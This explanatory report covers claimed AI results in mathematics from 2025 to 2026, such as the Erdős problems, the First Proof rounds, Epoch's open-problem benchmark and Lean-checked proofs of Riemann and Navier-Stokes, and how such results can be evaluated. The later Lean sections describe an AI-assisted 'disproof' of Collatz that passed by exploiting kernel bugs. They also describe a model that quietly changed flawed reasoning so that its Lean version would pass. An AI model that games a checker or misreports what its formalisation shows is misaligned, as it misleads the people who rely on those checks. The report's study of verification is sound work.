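The objection is fair about the medal, but it matters less for judging ability. A proof that loses a point for a missing detail is still nearly complete, and any mathematician could read OpenAI's proofs. The organisers also said that official grading could confirm that proofs were correct, but not how much computing either company had used or whether people had helped.

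### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of questions, some famous and some that he mentioned once in a paper. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

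GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the claim a misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Finding a forgotten paper that uses different terms from the question is useful to mathematicians, and ordinary search engines do it badly. But finding a paper and finding a proof are different abilities, and readers of the announcement could not tell which one GPT-5 had used.

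Over the following months, AI systems did find new solutions to Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of these problems were obscure and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. There is also no sharp line between copying a solution and finding one. A model may repeat a published proof, combine known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it, or do something in between. Experts may need a long time to decide where a solution falls in this range.

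Bloom's site still listed 652 open problems in August 2026. A company could announce about 13 solutions whether it had tried all of them and solved 2%, or tried only 15 and solved 13. One team did report how many problems it had tried. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%.

### First Proof, February 2026

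*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that 11 mathematicians designed to avoid both forgotten papers and obscure problems. It consists of ten questions that came up in their own research, many of them lemmas, which are smaller results needed to prove a larger theorem. The mathematicians had solved each question in about five pages or less, but had never posted the answer online or presented it in a talk. Like open problems, the questions therefore had no public answer to copy, but the organisers knew that a solution existed and roughly how hard it was to find.

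The group posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on February 13, about a week after the questions. Beforehand, they had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's best public models and excluded any for which a model found an existing answer they had missed. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' conversations. Google would still keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30, so both companies briefly held some of the questions before they were published.

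Anyone could take part, with any amount of human help, and the organisers did not grade the results. Abouzaid and colleagues said the questions should not yet be considered a benchmark, because they were too few and had no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. It said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed its proof for a sixth problem, but changed its mind after the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, appeared to solve six, although experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Together the two companies solved about eight, at least partially. The organisers' own tests of public models had produced two correct proofs, and amateurs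 and professionals who linked several models together that week produced only one more.

Nobody could tell how much of the gap between eight and three came from better models. OpenAI had used an unreleased model that was still in training, and it solved more of the problems as the week went on. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested retrying an approach that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented on them, and in some cases chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged the process was less clean than a proper evaluation. Google said no person had intervened in its system's work, but outsiders could not check this.

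Choosing the best attempt is a bigger advantage here than on most benchmarks, because it takes an expert to recognise a correct proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that along with about eight solutions, the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Wrong proofs often cited a real paper for a stronger result than it contained, or contained a mistake that was hard to spot in a long calculation. Users without OpenAI's or Google's mathematicians would have had to separate the correct proofs from the wrong ones themselves.

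### The second round and after

In the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves and accepted only those built on publicly available models (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Harvard FAS reports that they turned down offers to test companies' internal models. The four systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that called public models many times. Each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer without human help.

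One problem can be put in terms of shareholders. Several people own all the shares in a company, and each independently votes yes with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, with probability at least p, the yes voters hold at least a fraction p of the shares. The mathematicians who contributed the problem could prove that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to about one third.

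Thirty experts graded the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each one and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the correction.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system, meaning a proof that needed no more than minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). One system solved a problem about random processes by a new method that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that had taken its contributor about two weeks of part-time work.

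Keeping the answers unpublished did not prevent the systems from borrowing published arguments. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting the contributor's published proof of a related theorem. Several solutions used terminology and even labels from that publication without citing it. The contributor had written in advance that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not might spend years on it. The result is better evidence that the systems can apply a known argument in a new setting than that they can invent one.

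Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, compared the systems unfavourably with top mathematicians. But the human score was ten out of ten by design, because the organisers used only problems that their contributors had solved. The problems came from ten different areas of mathematics, and no one person attempted them all.

The expert grading was also less certain than it appears from the totals. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes how researchers turned the referees' reports into test data for automatic proof checkers. They left out one system whose proofs were full of errors and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which reduced about 30 solutions to 16. Only three of those counted as correct, so the researchers probably treated even a difference over a small error as a disagreement. Even so,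 two experts reading the same proof often came to different conclusions.

In October, a third round tested five systems on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used alone, solved seven. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra along with other models, cost $1,888 to run, while Astra alone cost $36. The only system built on a model that anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3, solved none.

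| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative marks for wrong proofs |
| Best single result | 6, one disputed | 6 | 9 |
| Problems that at least one system solved | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

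*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the last two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Each round also had only ten problems. With a 75% chance of solving each problem in both rounds, ProofCouncil would still have solved at least three more in the later round by luck about 10% of the time. The October announcement also implies that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June, not six. The improvement is probably real, but these tests cannot measure its size.

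### The unit distance conjecture, May 2026

First Proof tested whether AI could find proofs that mathematicians already had. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, which nobody had resolved before.

The question is how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance one, and each pair involves two points.

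A grid can contain more pairs if the chosen distance is longer than the spacing. On a grid of whole numbers, each inner point has 12 others at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That makes about 6n pairs among n points. At distance √65, each inner point has 16 others, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which makes about 8n pairs. Shrinking the whole grid turns the chosen distance into one unit. With larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of pairs per point grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

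Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ, there are arrangements of as many points as you like with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. If δ were 0.01, the extra factor for a trillion points would be only about 1.3. But the factor keeps growing as a power of n, which most experts had thought impossible.

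Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood, Litt and Bloom, checked the proof and published their comments the same day. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from a research institute that supports international restrictions on AI, lists all nine. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". OpenAI had invited the comments, but this is a much smaller problem than a company grading its own benchmark, because the proof was public and any mathematician who found a mistake could have said so.

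Adamczewski and Bloom count the problem among the few famous ones that AI had solved, each the subject of numerous papers and partial results, and they call these solutions a watershed. Bloom explained in his commentary for a later Epoch project that the proof applied deep existing results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to a field where people had not used them.

Two of the other complaints were harder to rule out. OpenAI described the work as autonomous and the model as general-purpose, but outsiders had not watched the run in the way First Proof's organisers would. They also could not tell how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

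### Hoel's demand for a control

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, accepted that the result was historic but argued that it did not show the new model was smarter than its predecessors. In *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he wrote that OpenAI should have run the same test on older models as a control. Without one, the discovery might reflect a long search through open problems, better prompts, or something unusually easy about this problem.

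Hoel's example was that the mathematician Xiao Ma had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found few hints. Ma had told the model that a disproof was known, asked for some profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model made such discoveries easier. Hoel compared this to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who believes he needs a magic feather to fly. In this comparison, the hints are the feather, and OpenAI had spent a fortune on a model that didn't need them.

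Hoel's objection does not affect the theorem, because the conjecture is false whichever model found the disproof. Mathematicians had missed that disproof for 80 years. If a product that ordinary customers could already buy was also able to find it, AI was more capable than the announcement implied.

The objection does weaken any conclusion about the speed of progress. The date of a discovery depends on when someone gave a model the problem and enough computing power, which may be long after models became able to solve it. If models available months earlier could have solved the unit distance problem, the announcement in May was not evidence of a sudden jump in capability that month.

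Ma's run was a poor control, however. Most experts expected the conjecture to be true, so telling the model it was false saved it from trying to prove it. Hoel thought this hint minor because a program could supply it automatically. For only twice the cost, a company could tell a model that every open problem has a known proof, and then that every one has a known disproof. But most of those claims would be false, and the model would probably produce many convincing wrong proofs that experts would have to check. A clean control would also need to prevent the older model from accessing the published disproof.

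A single success is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. If the older model had a 1% chance on each try and the new one 50%, the older model would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. Both models could solve the problem, even though the new one would succeed 50 times as often per try. Brown's reply amounts to a claim that the success rate improved in this way, but OpenAI would need to publish success rates for both models under the same conditions to support it.

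Adamczewski and Bloom later ran a test similar to Hoel's control, using other problems. Their benchmark required models to write proofs that a computer could check. They gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open Erdős conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

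Two solutions against none would be weak evidence, but Epoch also reran Astra on the same problems. It solved those two in all ten attempts, including the original ones, while the four older models had failed in all eight of theirs. If the older models had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all eight attempts would fail about one time in 256. The newer model was therefore better on these problems. The older models might still have succeeded with hints or more money, and some may have found an argument but failed to write it in a form the computer could check.

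Hoel had also asked why existing models were not solving many more problems if they were so close. Models solved many more that autumn, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on open problems in a single day.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI started FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026, partly to provide what it calls a denominator, a fixed list of problems against which readers can judge announced successes. The list grew from 14 problems to 50 by the end of July. Nobody knew the solutions, so the collection avoided the main weakness of Epoch's first FrontierMath benchmark, which was that its sponsor, OpenAI, had most of the answers.

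Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers according to who would care about a solution. The examples come from the 14 original problems.

| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, posed ten or more years ago, but it is no large programme's priority | Build a network that avoids certain patterns |
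| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as typical work | Construct a family of surfaces with any number of singular points |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would want to understand the outline | Find a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23 |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know, whatever their field | Find a method to tell whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

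Assigning the tiers in advance makes it harder to exaggerate or downplay a result afterwards. In its *FrontierMath* launch announcement, Epoch AI also listed reasons it might later discount a solution, including human help, an overlooked earlier result, and a brute-force computer search.

A program called a verifier checks each solution, which is possible because the solution to most of the problems is an object that is hard to find but easy to test. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid, far too many to try.

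Other verifiers give only strong evidence that a solution is correct. If a problem asks for a method that works for every whole number, the verifier tries the method on selected large numbers for which nobody knows an answer. Epoch tests each verifier on related problems with known solutions, but on July 31 it removed two problems, including the one about knots, because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect mathematician probably could not solve them all.

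Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, and by September 2026 only OpenAI had done so. A verifier does not contain the answer, so there is nothing to memorise, but a buyer can privately test as many attempts as it likes. Epoch requires buyers to report successes but not failures. Its own tests have a fixed budget, which was four attempts per problem at launch. In June it stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, so readers can see which problems remain unsolved but not how many attempts at each have failed.

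The first AI solution came in March 2026. Will Brian, a mathematician, had posed the problem with Paul Larson in 2019 and had since tried several times to solve it without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting a model to solve it, and three other models later solved it too. Brian planned to publish the solution. In July, Epoch removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. It had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution in March for a similar reason.

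Epoch may have been right to make both downgrades, since some problems turn out to be easier or less important than they looked. But the downgrades went against the purpose of rating problems in advance. Readers have reason to suspect that Epoch lowered the ratings because AI had solved the problems. If they trust the new ratings instead, they have reason to doubt Epoch's first ratings of the other problems.

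Deciding who had solved a problem was just as difficult. On August 11, Epoch marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, although the team had worked with AI and one member said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human and AI reasoning. The next day, Epoch provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a researcher at Anthropic had reported on behalf of three people and Claude. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It advises anyone who needs a yes-or-no count to count these as AI solutions.

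The rule for sharing credit can therefore change the headline result. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported in August that AI had not solved anything in the top two tiers. Epoch had rated M23 a major advance, and the team's description of its work seems to fit the new label. Under the September rule, AI would probably have had its first major advance by August.

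The editorial board expected that requiring verifiers would favour certain kinds of mathematics. Most open problems require a proof that something is always true, which no single object can provide. Romik pointed out that the benchmark could accept a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because one counterexample would be enough. The benchmark could not have accepted the proof that an Anthropic researcher found with Claude in November 2026.

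## Results that a computer can check, August to November 2026

Some answers, such as those that Epoch AI's verifiers test, do not need a trusted scorer because anyone can check them by running a short program. In October 2026, Anthropic announced an answer of this kind, which settled an old question in cryptography.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000, NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve comes with a 20-byte number called a *seed*. A public formula turns the seed into the curve, so anyone can confirm that the two match. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. Some people suspected that the NSA had searched for seeds whose curves had a weakness only it knew about.

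The most popular story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had scrambled a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. In 2023, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes.

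The seeds turned out to come from drand48, an ordinary random number generator. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

1. Start the generator from the computer's clock, which counts seconds.
2. Draw 20 bytes and treat them as a candidate seed.
3. Derive a curve from the candidate by the published formula.
4. If the curve fails the standard's tests, draw the next 20 bytes and try again.

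Valsorda wrote his own program to check this. With the clock set to 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the P-256 curve. Six starting times in 1997 and 1998 reproduce the seeds of ten published curves.

The match can't be a coincidence. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Running the procedure for every second of 1997 and 1998, and taking the first 10,000 candidates from each, would produce fewer than 10¹² of them. An unrelated seed has less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of being among those, and the procedure reproduces ten seeds.

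The finding also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had deliberately picked its starting second, it would have had only about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from. The best-known scheme for planting a weakness needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. The six starting times also produce 11 valid seeds that nobody published, which remains unexplained.

Nobody had known the answer, so the model could not have memorised it. Valsorda's program would give the same output whoever had found the procedure, so running it doesn't show how Claude found the answer. The claims that Claude took half an hour and had no hints come from Anthropic's account. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the bounty together, and one of them, Steve Weis, had earlier written an article on the joke-phrase theory.

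### How a computer checks a proof

Most theorems can't be tested by running a program, because they make a claim about infinitely many cases. A computer can still check a proof written in a suitable language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

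Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, the language most popular among mathematicians, at Microsoft in 2013. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

Here is a small theorem in Lean, which says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
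    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line is a *definition*. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The next two lines are the *statement* that, for any m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even. The names hm and hn label the two assumptions.

Everything after "by" is the *proof*. It takes numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b, and uses a + b as the number whose double is m + n. The word "omega" calls a program that does routine arithmetic.

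Lean proofs rely on *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, including a version of the axiom of choice.

Lean expands the short proof above into a much longer one with every logical step written out. The *kernel*, a small program inside Lean, then checks each step and rejects any that does not follow. If the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts is valid even if an AI model wrote it or omega contains mistakes.

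The kernel doesn't check whether a definition matches its name. Suppose the author of the definition above had swapped two letters and written k = 2n instead of n = 2k. Every number would then count as even, because every number has a double (for 7, k is 14). Lean would accept a proof that all whole numbers are even, and the proof would be valid, since the claim would mean only that every number can be doubled. The theorem about sums would also still pass, but it would be trivial.

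An impossible assumption causes the same problem. The statement "if n is greater than 5 and less than 3, then n is even" is true because no such n exists to be an exception. The statement that every such n is odd is true for the same reason. The flaw is easy to see here, but it could be hard to spot in a theorem about fluids that lists a dozen technical conditions no fluid can satisfy together. One safeguard is to ask for a proof that at least one object meets all the conditions.

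An author can also leave a gap by writing "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a claim without proof for now, or by adding the difficult part as a new axiom. Both are easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and "sorry" appears in that list.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had written a formal version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It was 13 million lines long, which is too long for anyone to look for tricks by reading the code.

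### Buzzard's four questions

On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading figure in formal mathematics, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his blog, Xena. The post lists four questions that readers should ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof, especially one written by AI.

A formal statement can differ from the intended one. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless author might write it in Lean for all natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

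Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the computer's check.

Only a person who knows both Lean and the subject can answer this question, and the amount of work varies enormously. Buzzard's example takes a minute to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought Axiom's success in proving the theorem was the best evidence that the definitions were right, since a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably have made the statement false.

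**Does the code compile?** Compiling means running Lean on all of the code, which takes an unusually powerful computer when the proof is huge. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He said he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends running the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because code written by AI could in principle delete files.

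Even if the code compiles and appears to contain the right statement, the final theorem may not prove that statement, because a term in it could have been redefined under the same name. A tool called Comparator can detect this. A person writes the intended statement in a short separate file, using only Mathlib's definitions, and Comparator checks that the theorem proved in the large body of code is exactly the one in the short file. People then need to read only the short file.

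**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** In July 2026, one did.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture was false. The proof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

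The proof was wrong. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so an author could put nonsense there and prove anything. Lean's outer layer does check that part, but a program can bypass that layer and send its definitions directly to the kernel. On July 28, another user cut the Collatz file down to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

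The usual protection against a faulty kernel is to check the proof with a second kernel. The false disproof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before, but the Collatz test used an older version. The invalid part of the proof was where both kernels would miss it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

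Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival proof assistant, Isabelle, took this as a reason to doubt the value of extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he compares using them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura drew the opposite conclusion, because fooling both programs had required two different bugs. Soon afterwards, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in computer security to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a theorem that somebody had announced, so they do not quite meet Paulson's challenge, but they support De Moura by showing that the two kernels mostly have different bugs. Extra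 checkers are less useful when they share code. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the code containing it.

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that checks a proof with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two new ones. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. Con-ron is a translation into a different programming language, made to guard against faults in the software that turns Lean code into a running program.

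Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This is somewhat circular because a bug in the official kernel could have let a faulty proof through. The older kernels do not depend on con-leche's proof, so a false theorem would have to pass checks by several programs with different histories.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

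Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself does not settle on a value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros lie on one line, where the real part of s is 1/2. The position of the zeros determines how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume that Riemann was right.

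Four of the five theorems Alpöge proved extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the hypothesis itself in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Buzzard's questions as criteria.

| Question | How to answer it | Result for the Riemann proof |
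|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Experts read the statement and its definitions | The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Run Lean on all of it | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Compare it with a short file that contains only the statement | Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche both found an exact match |
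| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Recheck the exported proof with several kernels | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others accepted it |

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the easiest part to trust, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before Alpöge's announcement. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof, whereas a company that tests its own model can choose a benchmark after seeing the scores. In words, the statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

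There was also a way to avoid relying on the definition of the zeta function. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of the connection, and the combined proof of Robin's inequality passed Comparator. A reader who is unsure about Mathlib's zeta function can check this statement instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

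Several people ran the checks separately. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled on computers at the University of Waterloo, and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

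The Collatz affair showed why checks with extra kernels mattered. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code skips the checks in Lean's outer layer, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard, which is also how the false disproof had got through. The communities therefore tested an exported copy containing only the finished proof, so that no program hidden in the original files could interfere.

Some of the longest runs were still going the day after the certification, including the final stages of Comparator that Buzzard was waiting for. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The new version proves the same five statements and was easier to check. Rubinstein's team ran it through Comparator and six kernels in five hours, and every check passed.

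### What the certificate leaves out

The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, and nobody has to trust Anthropic to believe it. This makes the proof much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. Even if Anthropic had tried a thousand famous problems and failed at all the others, proving one conjecture that had been open since 1859 would be enough to show that AI can contribute to mathematics at this level.

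It is harder to establish how much of the proof Claude did. Alpöge is an expert in the field, but according to Maier, he credits the decisive idea to Claude in his note and says that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He traces the proof back to a method that had worked for a simpler version of the problem, which relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times, and Claude's idea was to imitate it with a long chain of constructions from another part of number theory.

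A kernel can check that the idea works, but not who came up with it. In their certificate, the communities congratulate Alpöge and do not mention Claude. Readers have to rely mainly on an Anthropic employee's account of how the work was divided, and that employee announced the result a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge addressed the timing in his note and rejected the cynical explanation for it.

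A finished proof also doesn't show how much computing it took. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, but the work could have involved one model on a few computers or thousands of copies running in parallel. The proof doesn't show how many attempts failed either, so readers can't use it to judge how often such projects succeed. Tao described the model as an internal one, so customers could not try it, and Hoel's objection about the lack of a control on older models applies here too.

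Maier wrote that no one, including Alpöge, could describe the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge had drafted a written version with Claude, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he decided not to publish it. Rubinstein used several AI models to prepare a guide to the part about the zeta function. The guide's second version, dated November 22, was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proved outright.

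### A written proof that differed from its Lean version

When a written proof does exist, readers may assume that Lean has checked it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water, a smooth flow pushed by an outside force can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a long paper and a Lean version, and described the Lean code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper.

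Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that their arguments differed in places. They argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the paper's reasoning, though they accept that the theorem is true and do not claim that the paper is wrong.

They illustrate the problem with a small example. The task is to show that

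x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which claimed that this expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression is 1 and the supposed equivalent is −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem passed, and the written proof was still wrong.

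This can happen whenever the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. The model revises its translation until it passes, and the test doesn't reward it for keeping the original reasoning. If that reasoning contains an error, the model can pass only by changing the reasoning.

One difference between the Navier-Stokes paper and the Lean code is in a bound on how rapidly a certain function can vary. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the function using m + 4 derivatives of the data that produce it. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker and does not confirm the paper's result.

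The difference comes from an infinite sum over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. The paper uses terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, and the Lean code uses terms that shrink with the fourth power. The paper's sum is also finite, because the number of grid points at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r. Together, those points contribute about r × r⁻³ = r⁻², and these contributions have a finite sum. The mismatch therefore does not indicate a mistake in the paper. The theorem does not need the stronger bound, because the Lean proof reaches the same conclusion without it.

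The paper and the Lean proof differ more in the other example. In a step that compares two possible flows, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using a measure of the difference between their velocities. The bound in the corresponding Lean theorem also uses a measure of how sharply that difference changes from place to place, so neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper also cites an advanced theorem from a textbook, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact.

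Bastounis and colleagues conclude that written proofs by AI need the same peer review as any others, even when a Lean version exists. They also prove that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, but this does not prevent people or models from comparing two particular texts. GPT-6 Astra described each of the Navier-Stokes mismatches in a little over three minutes when told which steps to examine, although checking them by hand was slow.

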